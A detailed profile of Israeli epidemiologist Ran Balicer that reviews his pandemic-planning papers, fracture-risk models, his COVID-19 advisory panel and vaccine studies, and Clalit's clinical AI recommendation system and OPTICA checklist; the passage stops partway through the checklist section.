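# Ran Balicer: epidemiologist, head of innovation at Clalit and member of the UN advisory body on AI

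## Medical training, pandemic planning and the Clalit Research Institute, to 2019

Ran Balicer is an Israeli public health physician who uses medical records to predict who will fall ill and tries to get doctors to act on the predictions. He is Chief Innovation Officer and Deputy Director-General of Clalit Health Services, the largest of the four non-profit health funds that insure all Israelis and provide or pay for their care. He also directs the research institute he founded there and is a professor at Ben-Gurion University. He chaired the expert team that advised Israel's government on COVID-19, and he sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

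Balicer earned his medical degree at Tel Aviv University, then a master's in public health and a doctorate in health systems management at Ben-Gurion University in Beersheba, according to a 2023 interview in The Jerusalem Post. He joined the Ben-Gurion faculty in 2004, according to CHIP's speaker note *Dr. Ran Balicer*, so he was already teaching when he finished his doctorate in 2007. His doctoral research was on how a country should prepare for an influenza pandemic, according to his Ben-Gurion University profile, which also lists an honorary professorship at the Charité hospital in Berlin from February 2025.

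### Planning for an influenza pandemic

In the early 2000s a lethal strain of bird flu was spreading in East Asia, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was calling the next human pandemic inevitable. Balicer's papers from those years deal with what a health service can do in the first months of a pandemic, before a vaccine is available.

*Influenza Outbreak Control in Confined Settings* (Balicer, Huerta and colleagues, 2005), which lists the Israel Defense Forces Medical Corps as an affiliation, describes an outbreak of ordinary influenza in January 2002 at a military base of about 3,000 people. Forty-eight patients came to the clinic in two days. An epidemiology team arrived on the third day, ran rapid tests on ten swabs, got one positive, and decided not to wait for laboratory results. Over the next two days, medical staff vaccinated 2,118 soldiers. The outbreak ended two weeks later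 with 85 cases of influenza-like illness, under 3% of the base, whereas outbreaks on other military bases had reached 37% to 45%.

The paper credits the control measures but acknowledges that there was no comparison group. New cases of influenza-like illness fell from 17 a day at the start to about three a day from the fourth day on, when vaccination had barely begun, and antibodies can take two weeks to develop. Isolation and sick leave, or the outbreak's own course, fit that drop better than vaccination does.

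A harder question was whether a government should buy antiviral drugs for a pandemic that might not come for decades. Israel's Ministry of Health had appointed a working group on pandemic preparation, and Balicer, Huerta and colleagues (2005), in *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, built a spreadsheet model to estimate the cost of each option. In their first scenario, nobody gets the drug, about a quarter of Israelis fall ill, 10,334 go to hospital, 2,855 die, and the economy loses $523.5 million. Health care accounts for $55.4 million of that loss and lost workdays for the rest.

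Next they estimated how many hospital stays, courses of antibiotics and lost workdays would be avoided under several ways of using oseltamivir (sold as Tamiflu). They converted the savings to money, multiplied them by the chance of a pandemic (three per century, as in the twentieth) and divided the result by the cost of the drug. A ratio above 1 means the stockpile pays for itself.

| Use of the drug | Return per $1, whole economy | Return per $1, health system alone |
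|---|---|---|
| Treat all patients | 2.44 | 0.30 |
| Treat only patients at high risk of complications | 3.68 | 1.51 |
| Give it to everyone for 50 days as prevention | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Give it to high-risk people for 50 days as prevention | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Treat patients and protect their close contacts for 7 days | 2.49 | 0.27 |

Lost work accounts for almost all of the difference between the two columns. In the model, treatment saves each patient one day off work, and that day accounts for most of the return. A health ministry that counted only its own budget would have reason to treat only high-risk patients.

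The result also depends on how often pandemics occur. At one per century instead of three, treating high-risk patients still returns 1.23, but every other option loses money. Under the least favourable set of the other assumptions, treating high-risk patients breaks even as long as pandemics occur more often than once in 80 years. Balicer and his co-authors deliberately chose cautious figures. For instance, they left out the value of lives saved, which they estimated would have raised the returns more than sixfold. The last row is the weakest because it is based on one simulation of communities of 2,000 people, and they warn that treating contacts could empty the stockpile before a second wave.

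Handing out a stockpile also requires staff. For *Local public health workers' perceptions toward responding to an influenza pandemic* (2006), Balicer, Omer and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone at three county health departments in Maryland between March and July 2005, and 308 people (58%) replied. Of the 303 who answered the main question, 163 (53.8%) said they would probably report for duty in a pandemic, so nearly half might stay at home even if they were not ill.

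The best predictor of willingness to come in was whether a worker thought their own role mattered. Of those who did, 86.8% were willing, and their odds of being willing (the share willing divided by the share unwilling) were 9.5 times those of their colleagues, with a wide margin of error (4.6 to 19.9). Fewer than a third of the staff saw their role that way, and only 40% expected to be asked to come in. The paper recommends training that tells each worker what their role is. That is sensible, but a one-off survey can't show that it would work, because people who already intend to come in may think their role important for that reason. The survey also measured intentions rather than behaviour, in three small departments that were not chosen at random. An earlier survey of 6,248 health workers in New York did have a similar result, with 48% willing to work through a SARS outbreak.

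### How Clalit works

Clalit began in 1911 as a mutual aid society and belonged to the Histadrut, Israel's labour federation, until 1995, when the National Health Insurance Law separated the health funds from their parent organisations and entitled every citizen to cover. Members can switch funds on several dates a year. Clalit both insures its members and provides their care. According to The Jerusalem Post, it has nearly five million members, slightly over half the country, and runs 14 medical centres and more than 1,500 primary care clinics.

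The state pays Clalit by capitation, a fixed sum per member instead of a fee per procedure. Clalit therefore loses money on a hospital stay it could have prevented, whereas a hospital paid by the procedure would earn from it. This gives Clalit a financial reason to prevent illness only if members stay long enough for the savings to arrive; otherwise a rival insurer gets them. Technology Networks' *Clalit Research Institute*, which reproduces the institute's description of itself, puts five-year member retention above 95%. "We succeed when patients stay healthy over time," Balicer told ICT&Health in *Our predictive algorithms close 250,000+ care gaps monthly* (2026).

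In an earlier paper, *Interventions for reducing readmissions*, Balicer, Shadmi and Israeli (2013) discussed patients who return to hospital within about a month of discharge. They observed that in most health systems, hospitals' wish to fill beds still outweighs any reward for keeping patients out. They thought Israel was better placed, partly because its hospitals were so full, with occupancy at 99% against an OECD average of 76%. Overcrowding therefore provided some of the incentive to prevent readmissions that is credited to capitation. They also judged that the health ministry's target of a 20% cut in readmissions within two years was probably out of reach for the larger funds, and suggested 2% to 4% a year.

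The same structure produces unusually good data. Clalit set up an integrated electronic record in the mid-1990s, with some entries going back to the start of that decade. Each person's record combines diagnoses, laboratory results, hospital stays, and medicines both prescribed and collected. Since few members leave, a researcher can follow someone from a blood test to a heart attack fifteen years later.

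Findings drawn from records of ordinary care are called real-world evidence. Randomised trials instead assign treatment by lot, so that the two groups differ only by chance. But trials often enrol patients quite unlike the ones a family doctor sees, many of whom are old and have several diseases. At a meeting in Tel Aviv in 2015, recorded in WHO's *Technical meeting on addressing real-life complexities* (2015), Balicer argued that medicine needs observational research for this reason. Observational research does not assign treatment at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records will make the drug look harmful. Researchers can pair each treated person with a similar untreated one, but this removes only the differences that the records capture.

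### The research institute

Clalit set up the Clalit Research Institute as a separate entity in 2010, with Balicer as founding director, according to the Koret Foundation's *US-Israel Collaborations*. Its stated purpose was to turn health data into decisions about policy and care. The work had started slightly earlier. Balicer told ICT&Health that by the end of 2009 Clalit had at least ten years of usable records, and that it searched them for patients likely to develop chronic kidney disease within a year or two so that their family doctors could intervene. He said they called this data mining or logistic regression at the time, not AI. The institute still had fewer than a hundred people in 2023.

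WHO made the institute a collaborating centre for research on noncommunicable diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease. The inaugural ceremony took place on 10 March 2015 (WHO, 2015). As a collaborating centre, the institute was to help with policy and planning under WHO's global action plan for 2013 to 2020, and to advise on new sources of data for tracking these diseases.

At the meeting held the same day, Clalit staff showed experts from ten countries how they searched records for people whose kidney function was slowly declining and scored hospital patients for their risk of readmission soon after discharge. They also described a programme to help smokers quit that had at first failed because doctors and nurses were mostly not giving the short advice session it depended on. The doctors and nurses did not believe that the advice worked, though managers had assumed that they lacked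 time. The programme took off only after thorough training.

### Predicting fractures

A prediction model is a program that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. To build one, researchers take people's records as they stood on a past date, note who later broke a hip, for example, and fit a formula linking the earlier facts to the later event. The formula can then calculate a probability from a new patient's record.

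Such a model may rank people's risk badly. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later had a fracture than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 50%. A model that ranks people well may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are too high or too low. For example, about 10% of the people it gives a 5% risk may go on to break a bone.

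Dagan, Cohen-Stavi and colleagues (2017), in *External validation and comparison of three prediction tools*, tested for both faults. Noa Dagan was the institute's chief data officer, and Balicer supervised the study. The team wanted to know how well three tools developed outside Israel, QFracture, FRAX and Garvan, would predict fractures in Israelis. They took 1,054,815 Clalit members aged 50 to 90, computed the risk each tool would have given them in 2010, and compared it with the fractures in their records up to 2014. In that time 2.7% broke a hip, and 7.7% had a major fracture of the kind caused by osteoporosis (loss of bone).

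For hip fractures, QFracture had an AUC of 82.7%, FRAX 81.5% and Garvan 77.8%. QFracture's lead had been larger in earlier studies, probably because they included much younger adults, according to Dagan and her colleagues. When they widened the age range to 30 to 100, QFracture's AUC rose to 88.0%. It is easy to distinguish a 35-year-old's risk from an 85-year-old's, so an AUC is hard to interpret without knowing who was tested.

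Calibration was worse, with all three tools underestimating the risk. A later review, *Screening for the primary prevention of fragility fractures*, cites a cohort of exactly this size in which people had 2.17 times as many hip fractures as Garvan predicted, though it rates the evidence as low-certainty. A doctor who used such a tool to treat everyone above a fixed level of risk would miss many patients, however well the tool ranked them. The paper concludes that QFracture and FRAX both need recalibrating before a health service adopts them.

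Another obstacle is that doctors seldom use these tools, because somebody has to gather the inputs. The institute's next study tried to avoid this problem by using computed tomography (CT) scans that patients had already had for other reasons. Balicer co-authored the conference paper, *Automatic evaluation of routine computed tomography scans for prediction of osteoporotic fractures* (Dagan, Elnekave and colleagues), which was presented in Jerusalem in September 2019. The full paper, *Automated opportunistic osteoporotic fracture risk assessment using computed tomography scans*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020.

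Software from the Israeli company Zebra Medical Vision analysed each chest or abdominal scan to detect collapsed vertebrae, measure the density of the spongy bone in the lower spine, and estimate the score that a dedicated bone-density scan would have given. A model combined these results with age and sex, which the scan file already contains. The team ran the model on 48,227 Clalit members aged 50 to 90 with scans from before mid-2012, and followed their records for five years. They compared the model's predictions with those of FRAX, calculated without a bone-density measurement.

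Ridley reports in *AI enables screening of fracture risk from CT scans* that the scans had an AUC of 70.9% for major fractures, against 69.1% for FRAX. For hip fractures, the scans had 76.0% and FRAX 75.1%, close enough that the team claimed only that the scans did no worse. Combining the two methods gave 72.3% for major fractures and 77.2% for hip fractures.

These gains are small, and the comparison may slightly favor the scans because the researchers had to estimate missing FRAX inputs statistically. The method's main appeal is that it uses existing scans and doesn't require asking the patient anything. However, the software could extract the two markers it needed in only 83.6% of cases. People who have had a CT scan are also not typical, since 10.6% of this group had a major fracture within five years, compared with 7.7% in the 2017 study. The study did not test whether flagging people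 prevents fractures, which would also require calling patients in, arranging a proper bone scan and starting treatment. RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* describes these steps as part of more recent screening work. Balicer said in Calcalist's *Prof. Ran Balicer* in 2026 that Clalit now uses such scans in its everyday system for family doctors.

Balicer's titles changed as the institute went from studying predictions to using them. In January 2013 he was an associate professor and directed both the institute and Clalit's Health Policy Planning Department. *Professor Ran Balicer*, an undated Council on Foreign Relations speaker note that mentions the WHO designation, still lists him in policy planning, and the fracture paper of January 2017 still lists him as an associate professor. A speaker profile for the 2020 conference of PMWC, a precision medicine meeting,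 lists him as Clalit's Director of Innovation and a full professor. Together, these sources place his move from policy planning to innovation between 2015 and 2020. By 2023 he was Chief Innovation Officer and Deputy Director-General.

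## Advising Israel's government on COVID-19 and measuring the vaccine, 2020 to 2022

The coronavirus reached Israel in February 2020. Over the next two years Balicer, whose doctorate was on pandemic planning, chaired a panel of experts that advised the government. His research team also published some of the first measurements of how well the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine worked outside clinical trials.

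### Who advised and who decided

Israel had several groups of COVID-19 experts with overlapping memberships. During the first wave, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the National Security Council in charge of coordinating the ministries. The council took advice from a team led by Eli Waxman, a physicist at the Weizmann Institute. The team's summary report, *דו"ח מסכם* (2020), is dated 10 May 2020 and lists members from computer science, the military and the finance ministry.

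Balicer's expert advisory team probably began with the appointment of Ronni Gamzu, a former director-general of the Health Ministry, as national coronavirus coordinator in July 2020. Gabi Barbash had turned the job down in a dispute over its powers. The health minister insisted that the coordinator answer to him, while Barbash wanted to report to a parliamentary committee, according to Globes' *Gamzu to be Covid-19 chief as Barbash declines* (2020). Gamzu then announced a "professional" COVID cabinet of health experts. Its members included Barbash and the public health professor Nadav Davidovitch, according to Israel National News.

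The same outlet later described Balicer as head of the Health Ministry's cabinet of experts, and Davidovitch sat on the panel Balicer chaired in 2021. This suggests the panel grew out of Gamzu's group and reported to the ministry. The OECD's speaker biography, *Ran Balicer*, also lists him as a pandemic adviser to the government and the Prime Minister's Office.

The panel wasn't independent of the officials it advised. Globes' *Israel's Covid experts say no cause for alarm* listed 12 members in June 2021, three of whom were running the response: Nachman Ash, by then the national coordinator; Sharon Alroy-Preis, the ministry's head of public health services; and her deputy. Another member, Boaz Lev, headed the separate government committee on vaccines.

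The panel could only make recommendations. Formal authority lay with the coronavirus cabinet, a committee of ministers that the government created in May 2020 but did not authorize to make decisions on its behalf until late July. The coordinator's authority was vaguer. He never received a letter of appointment or a definition of his powers, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Managing Covid-19 Pandemic at the National Level* (2021).

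### Lockdowns in 2020

Ministers had begun departing from expert advice before Balicer's panel existed. The National Security Council and its experts set seven conditions for leaving the first lockdown, including a working system for tracing infections. When the lockdown ended, the government had met one condition in full and four in part. The experts had also asked for two weeks between easings of the rules, to see the effect of each step before taking the next. Ministers approved a faster timetable and then sped it up again in May and June.

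As cases rose in July, the coronavirus cabinet did not meet for a month. Ministers put off a new lockdown that summer on the advice of Gamzu and other experts, according to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *PM Netanyahu convenes the Corona Cabinet* (2020). Gamzu acknowledged that no country with as much illness as Israel had coped without a lockdown, but he hoped to bring cases down by 1 September. The second lockdown began on 18 September. Israel's State Comptroller concluded that the cabinet's delays in July and August had made it harder to reduce infections and contributed to the lockdown.

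That finding supports faster decisions, but it doesn't show that the experts always wanted stricter ones, since Gamzu had argued for waiting. The government also consulted more than one group. When ministers considered easing the second lockdown in October, they heard from the coordinator and the Health Ministry and received the views of three other professors, including Waxman, according to the Prime Minister's Media Adviser's *Statement on Corona Cabinet advance consultation* (2020).

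### The Green Pass and the Delta wave

Israel introduced a Green Pass as it came out of its third lockdown in February 2021. The certificate let vaccinated and recovered people into places such as restaurants and concert halls. By June infections were so low that Balicer's panel had not met for two months, but then the more contagious Delta variant arrived.

Globes reported that the panel considered letting the virus spread. Some argued that the public would accept the resulting deaths. The panel rejected the idea because tens of thousands of people might still need hospital care, and nobody knew how many people, including children, would have lasting symptoms. It also thought eliminating the virus was unrealistic, because the public would not accept the necessary measures and travellers would keep bringing in new variants.

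It chose to hold infections down while disrupting daily life as little as possible. It recommended more vaccination, tighter controls at the airport, better ventilation and easier testing. It advised against bringing back the Green Pass yet, but wanted the legal and practical groundwork ready. Its members could not agree on what level of illness should bring it back. The government reintroduced the pass about a month later, as cases climbed.

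At first the government's policy was close to the panel's. In July ministers adopted a strategy of "soft and smart" containment with minimal harm to routine and the economy, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Management of the Covid-19 Pandemic at the National Level* (2024). By September the government and the panel disagreed about whether the strategy was working. Israel was recording 8,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, and nearly 1,200 people had died in the wave.

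The panel called the government's policies dangerous and destructive, according to *COVID advisory panel blasts government's 'failed' policies* (Golan and Reznik, 2021). It wanted a limit of 300 people at indoor gatherings, tighter rules in schools and wider use of an antibody treatment. It warned that hospitals were already struggling to give every critically ill patient the best care and might soon have to put younger patients first. It also accused the government of avoiding restrictions so that it would not have to compensate businesses.

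Prime Minister Naftali Bennett, who had replaced Netanyahu in June, said he respected the experts but told reporters that "imposing more and more sweeping restrictions on citizens is not the government's policy," according to Israel Hayom's *Health Ministry officials decry humiliation at hands of PM at UN* (2021). Israel Today reported that an unnamed official called the panel unreliable and accused it, and Alroy-Preis in particular, of having an "agenda".

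A limit of 300 people indoors is less strict than a lockdown, so Bennett was partly replying to a demand that the panel had not made. The wave receded that autumn without a lockdown, but more than three million Israelis had received a third vaccine dose by 24 September, and the Green Pass was back in force. The fall in cases therefore can't show whether the extra limits would have saved lives.

The panel's influence was also uncertain because ministers were not making all the decisions. In August Bennett had verbally appointed a defence ministry official to run a new coordinating forum, which usually met without ministers. The State Comptroller of Israel found that the forum made some significant decisions without informing the coronavirus cabinet.

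### Measuring the vaccine

Israel began vaccinating people on 20 December 2020 and did so unusually quickly. That month Pfizer had offered to supply enough vaccine for the adult population within three months in return for data on infections and side effects, according to the State Comptroller of Israel. The state gave Pfizer only aggregate figures, which the Health Ministry also published. Clalit's researchers could study the vaccine in much more detail because they had individual records for 4.7 million members.

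Pfizer's randomised trial had found the vaccine 95% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. But the trial had only ten severe cases, too few for a reliable estimate of protection against severe disease, and it enrolled people with chronic diseases only if their condition was stable. Dagan, Barda and colleagues (2021), in *BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Mass Vaccination Setting*, measured the vaccine's effect in ordinary use. Balicer was the senior author, and Miguel Hernán and Marc Lipsitch of Harvard were co-authors.

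The team compared matched pairs of people, a design called a matched cohort study. They first wrote down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitated it as closely as the records allowed. This method is called target trial emulation, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes the Clalit study as one of the method's first uses for COVID-19 vaccines.

Members could enter the study if they were at least 16, had belonged to Clalit for a year and had never tested positive. The team left out health workers, nursing home residents and people confined to their homes, whose risks varied too much to match well. They also left out anyone who had contacted the health system in the previous three days, because they might already be falling ill.

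Each day until 1 February 2021, the researchers looked for an unvaccinated match for each newly vaccinated person. The two had to match on age, sex, neighbourhood, population group (general Jewish, Arab or ultra-Orthodox), pregnancy, number of conditions that raise the risk of severe COVID-19, and number of flu vaccinations in the past five years. Neighbourhood mattered because infection and vaccination rates varied widely between neighbourhoods. Flu vaccinations served as a rough measure of how readily someone seeks preventive care.

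Of 1,163,534 eligible vaccinated people, 596,618 were matched with an unvaccinated person. Those left unmatched were often older, because so many older people had been vaccinated early that few unvaccinated matches remained. The study group was therefore younger and healthier than the vaccinated population as a whole.

The speed of the campaign caused another difficulty, because many of the unvaccinated partners soon got the vaccine themselves. When that happened, the researchers stopped following both members of the pair, since the one vaccinated first no longer had an unvaccinated person to be compared with. This cut short the follow-up of 44% of pairs, and the average follow-up was only 15 days. The newly vaccinated partner could re-enter the study on the vaccinated side with a new partner, as 86,601 people did.

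Since people stayed in the study for different lengths of time, simply counting cases would mislead. The team used a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which works out each day's risk among the people still in the study. Multiplying together the daily chances of staying well gives the chance of staying well for the whole period, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk. Vaccine effectiveness is then:

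effectiveness = 1 − (risk among the vaccinated ÷ risk among the unvaccinated)

For symptomatic illness from a week after the second dose, the paper reports an effectiveness of 94% and 4.61 fewer cases per 1,000 vaccinated people. These figures imply a risk of about 4.9 per 1,000 among the unvaccinated (4.61 ÷ 0.94) and 0.3 per 1,000 among the vaccinated (4.9 − 4.6). About 217 people had to be fully vaccinated to prevent one symptomatic case during that short period (1,000 ÷ 4.61). Over a longer period, fewer would have been needed.

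Dagan and colleagues reported these results, with 95% confidence intervals for the last period:

| Outcome | Days 14–20 after first dose | Days 21–27 after first dose | From 7 days after second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded infection | 46% | 60% | 92% (88–95) |
| Symptomatic illness | 57% | 66% | 94% (87–98) |
| Hospital admission | 74% | 78% | 87% (55–100) |
| Severe illness | 62% | 80% | 92% (75–100) |
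| Death | 72% | 84% | Too few deaths |

The first two rows are based on thousands of cases, and the others on 369 hospital admissions, 229 severe cases (174 among the unvaccinated and 55 among the vaccinated) and 41 deaths. The study still had many more severe cases than the trial. After two doses, the vaccine protected people over 70 about as well as younger adults. It may have worked slightly less well in people with three or more chronic conditions, with an estimated effectiveness of 89% against symptomatic illness, though the margin of error was wide (68% to 98%).

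### Were the two groups really alike?

People who get vaccinated early may also be healthier or more careful. If so, they would catch COVID-19 less often even if the vaccine did nothing. This is the main objection to such studies, and the researchers had a way to test for this bias.

A vaccine takes time to work, and in the randomised trial the two groups' infection rates began to separate about 12 days after the first dose. Any earlier difference between the Clalit groups had to come from something other than the vaccine. When the researchers matched people only on age and sex, the vaccinated group did better almost from the start. With full matching, the groups had similar rates in the days just before day 12 and then separated, as in the trial.

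The one exception was in the very first days, when the unvaccinated group had more cases, probably because people who feel ill put off their vaccination. This could also distort the study later, whenever an unvaccinated partner who felt well got vaccinated and left the study. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis but kept these partners in the unvaccinated group for at least another week, and the results barely changed.

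These checks make it unlikely that existing differences explain an effect as large as 94%, but they can't rule out smaller differences between the groups. For example, 19.9% of the unvaccinated group smoked, against 16.4% of the vaccinated group. The first-days comparison also can't detect later changes in behaviour. People who felt protected may have met more friends, which would make the vaccine look worse, or taken fewer tests, which would make it look better. Testing habits matter less for hospital admissions, but those estimates are less precise.

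The short follow-up is a bigger limitation for policy. The study could not show how long protection lasted or, because it ended before Delta became common in Israel, how well the vaccine worked against that variant. Both questions were urgent by the summer. *A systematic review of effectiveness of BNT162b2 mRNA and ChAdOx1 adenoviral vector* also comments on the short follow-up.

### Side effects and the third dose

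*Safety of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 vaccine in a nationwide setting* (Barda, Dagan and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design to look for harm from the vaccine. The team compared about 885,000 vaccinated people with as many unvaccinated people over six weeks. To put the vaccine's risks in perspective, they also compared people who had caught the virus with similar people who had not.

Vaccination led to about 2.7 extra cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) per 100,000 people, and infection led to about 11. The vaccine also caused more swollen lymph nodes, and there were small increases in shingles and appendicitis. Infection raised the risk of several more dangerous conditions, including heart attacks and blood clots in the lungs.

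Everyone who gets the vaccine takes its risk of myocarditis, but only some unvaccinated people catch the virus, so the two myocarditis figures can't be compared directly when deciding whether to vaccinate. On these averages, vaccination reduces a person's risk of myocarditis only if their chance of infection is above about one in four. The overall case for vaccination is much stronger once the other harms of infection are counted. The averages also don't show the higher risk of myocarditis in young men. Balicer's panel had already considered a similar question in June, when it recommended vaccinating 12- to 15-year-olds and wanted parents to know that about one in 10,000 might be harmed.

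Israel began offering third doses at the end of July 2021. In *The Lancet* that October, Barda, Dagan, Balicer and colleagues compared 728,321 people who had received a third dose with the same number who had received only two, at least five months earlier. From a week after it was given, the third dose was 93% effective against hospital admission (88% to 97%), 92% against severe illness (82% to 97%) and 81% against death (59% to 97%). These figures compare three doses with two, not with no vaccination. Half of the participants were followed for 13 days or less, so the study could not show how long the benefit lasted.

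### Adviser and researcher

Balicer was advising on a policy while measuring its effects. The first vaccine study appeared on 24 February 2021, three days after Israel had reopened much of its economy with the Green Pass, and his panel later called vaccination the most important step against Delta. An adviser in that position has a reason to hope the vaccine works. The official who accused the panel of having an agenda attacked its advice on restrictions but did not dispute the vaccine research.

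The first study had some safeguards against bias. The team published its protocol and analysis plan, and its main result was within a percentage point of the randomised trial's. Researchers using another Israeli health fund's records and a different method estimated that one dose was 51% effective against infection, close to Clalit's 46%. But privacy rules prevent Clalit from sharing the raw data, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis.

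## Putting AI into Clalit's clinics, and the checklist that governs it

A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and Clalit's fracture studies did not test whether anyone would. Clalit's main tool for getting doctors to act is C-Pi, an AI system that searches members' records and proposes to their doctors preventive or corrective steps for individual patients.

### From a blood test to a new prescription

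Balicer usually explains the system with the example of a diabetes patient. A routine blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has declined. That night the system checks the result against the medicines in the patient's record and finds that a diabetes drug is no longer suitable. It then sends the family doctor a recommendation to call the patient in and change the treatment. Balicer gave this example at a New York conference in 2026, according to Calcalist's *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it*. He did not name the drug, but metformin is a common one that fits. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so it can build up to a harmful level when they weaken.

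The doctor reads the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Balicer told Calcalist in a separate interview that the patient then gets a text message explaining that the doctor consulted the AI system and made a recommendation.

The patient's record already contained everything needed to spot this problem, but a doctor might not have opened it until the next visit. The system checks the record without waiting for an appointment.

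The kidney example hardly needs machine learning, since a fixed rule linking the drug to a level of kidney function would catch it. Other recommendations, such as those for people who may have an undiagnosed infection, do need a prediction model. Balicer wrote in the opinion article *Responsible AI-driven healthcare* that Clalit chose from the beginning to use machine-learning methods that avoid the made-up facts large language models can produce. Such a model can still be wrong, for example when a patient has stopped taking a drug that is still on their record.

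The system appears as "AI Pro" in the Tel Aviv interview. This is probably a garbled form of C-Pi, because the description matches and Balicer said that all of Clalit's predictions go into a single system. He said it was on the desk of every general practitioner, nurse and clinical pharmacist. It covers heart disease and stroke, diabetes, high blood pressure, blood lipids, infectious diseases and osteoporosis, and Clalit was adding mental health. If a patient has chosen to have a genetic test, the system can also use the result, for example to suggest a different dose of a lipid-lowering drug.

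Balicer also told Calcalist that no other organisation in the world knows how to build such a system, introduce it at scale and keep evaluating it. He offered no comparison with other health systems to support this.

### How much doctors use it

Balicer has given several figures for the system's use, and they do not count the same thing.

| Where the figure appeared | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
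| Balicer's opinion article, written after a summit on 29 December | More than 100,000 a month | Recommendations that general practitioners adopted |
| Tel Aviv interview with Calcalist | 100,000 in January | Recommendations that the system generated and doctors reviewed |
| New York interview with Calcalist | 200,000 a month | Recommendations that general practitioners adopted |

The headline of his 2026 interview with ICT&Health gives a fourth figure, more than 250,000 "care gaps" closed each month. A care gap is a test or treatment a patient should have received but has not.

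The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If the system generated 100,000 recommendations in a month and doctors adopted more than 100,000 a month, they accepted nearly all of them. More likely, one of the figures is imprecise, or Balicer used "generated" and "adopted" interchangeably. The rise to 200,000 could reflect real growth, since Clalit was adding new diseases, or a different way of counting.

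The share of recommendations that doctors accept is missing. A low share would mean that the system wastes their time. A share close to 100% would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the advice is excellent or that busy doctors approve it without much thought. The difference matters because the doctor's review is the system's main safeguard.

A volume of 200,000 recommendations a month is plausible. Clalit had about 1,600 community clinics by late 2026, so this averages about 125 per clinic, or roughly six each working day. The yearly total is 2.4 million, roughly one for every two members.

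None of these figures measures health. For patients to benefit after a doctor adopts a recommendation, they have to come in and take the new drug, and it has to work better than the old one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway at the next visit. Clalit could estimate the system's effect by introducing a new type of recommendation in randomly chosen clinics a year before the others, then comparing hospital admissions between the two groups.

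Balicer cites published Clalit studies that he says found improvements of up to 100-fold "in certain diagnostic and treatment capabilities". Elsewhere, he describes a hundredfold gain in finding people with hepatitis C.

### Finding people with hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that can stay in the blood for years without symptoms and eventually cause cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or cancer. Current drugs cure more than 95% of patients, according to *Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Machine Learning-Enabled Primary Care Identification of Hepatitis C Virus*, but Balicer says that more than half of carriers are undiagnosed. Finding a carrier is therefore much more likely to improve someone's health than acting on most other warnings from a prediction model.

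Until a few years ago, Balicer told Calcalist, Clalit tested about 50,000 people a year and found 38 carriers. The Clalit Research Institute then developed a model that uses 25 years of patient records to pick out people at high risk. Among about 500 people whom the model selected, Clalit again found 38 carriers. The two rates are:

- Mass screening: 38 ÷ 50,000 = 0.076%, or one carrier for every 1,316 people tested
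- Selection by the model: 38 ÷ 500 = 7.6%, or one carrier for every 13 people tested

The second rate is 100 times the first. Balicer rounds them to "one patient in a thousand" and "one in ten", which slightly overstates the model's performance but keeps the ratio the same. Clalit found as many carriers with 49,500 fewer tests.

The hundredfold gain is in cases found per test, and it doesn't show how many carriers the model misses. Suppose 5,000 Clalit members had the virus without knowing it. The 38 would then be less than 1% of them, but the hundredfold figure would be the same. To estimate how many carriers the model was missing, Clalit would have to test a random sample of the people it rated as low-risk.

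The gain would also shrink if Clalit used the model more widely. If the 500 were the people with the highest scores, the next 500 would probably include fewer carriers, and the 500 after that fewer still. Testing 50,000 people chosen by the model would therefore find fewer than 3,800 carriers.

An American model shows how far apart the two measures can be. In *Finding undiagnosed patients with hepatitis C infection*, Doyle, Leavitt and Rigg (2020) used insurance claims and prescriptions from about ten million patients between 2010 and 2016. They found that patients had known symptoms of the disease, which a model could detect, an average of two to three years before diagnosis. When they set their programs to flag only the most likely cases, at least 95% of the people flagged had the virus, but the programs found only 10% of the carriers. In a group with 1,000 carriers, such a program would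 flag about 105 people, of whom about 100 would have the virus, and miss the other 900 carriers. Lowering the threshold finds more carriers but also produces more false alarms.

Clalit's result has one advantage over that of Doyle and colleagues, who tested their programs on past records. Clalit used its model to choose people for testing and found carriers who could then be treated.

Mass screening is also an easy method to beat. Doctors already know several risk factors for hepatitis C, including injecting drugs and a blood transfusion before blood banks could test for the virus. Comparing the model with a simple list of these factors would show how much the 25 years of records add. Mass screening is still useful because it reaches carriers whose records contain no clue. US health authorities recommend testing every adult once, although this costs far more per case found.

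### The OPTICA checklist

OPTICA is Clalit's checklist for judging an AI product before and after it enters care. The paper on it appeared in NEJM AI, a newer journal from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, though Balicer told Calcalist that it had been published in the New England Journal of Medicine itself.

The checklist has up to 77 items in 13 sections, grouped into four domains: clinical suitability, data, development and performance, and plans for deployment and monitoring. It requires five kinds of participant, including a clinical expert and the person responsible for the organisation's AI infrastructure, according to Ynet's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026). No single person can answer all the questions. Doctors may not know whether the training data were sound, for example, and engineers may need their help to judge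 whether a warning would change a patient's treatment.

The hepatitis C model can illustrate what each domain is for. The questions here are examples, not Clalit's own wording.

The first criterion is clinical suitability. The model does well on it because a blood test can confirm its prediction and a drug can cure the disease. A model that predicted an untreatable illness equally well might fail this criterion.

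The questions about data are harder. The model learns from people already diagnosed, and doctors do not test everyone equally. If they mostly tested people from certain communities, the model may predict who gets tested instead of who is infected. It may also work poorly for recent immigrants, whose Clalit records are short.

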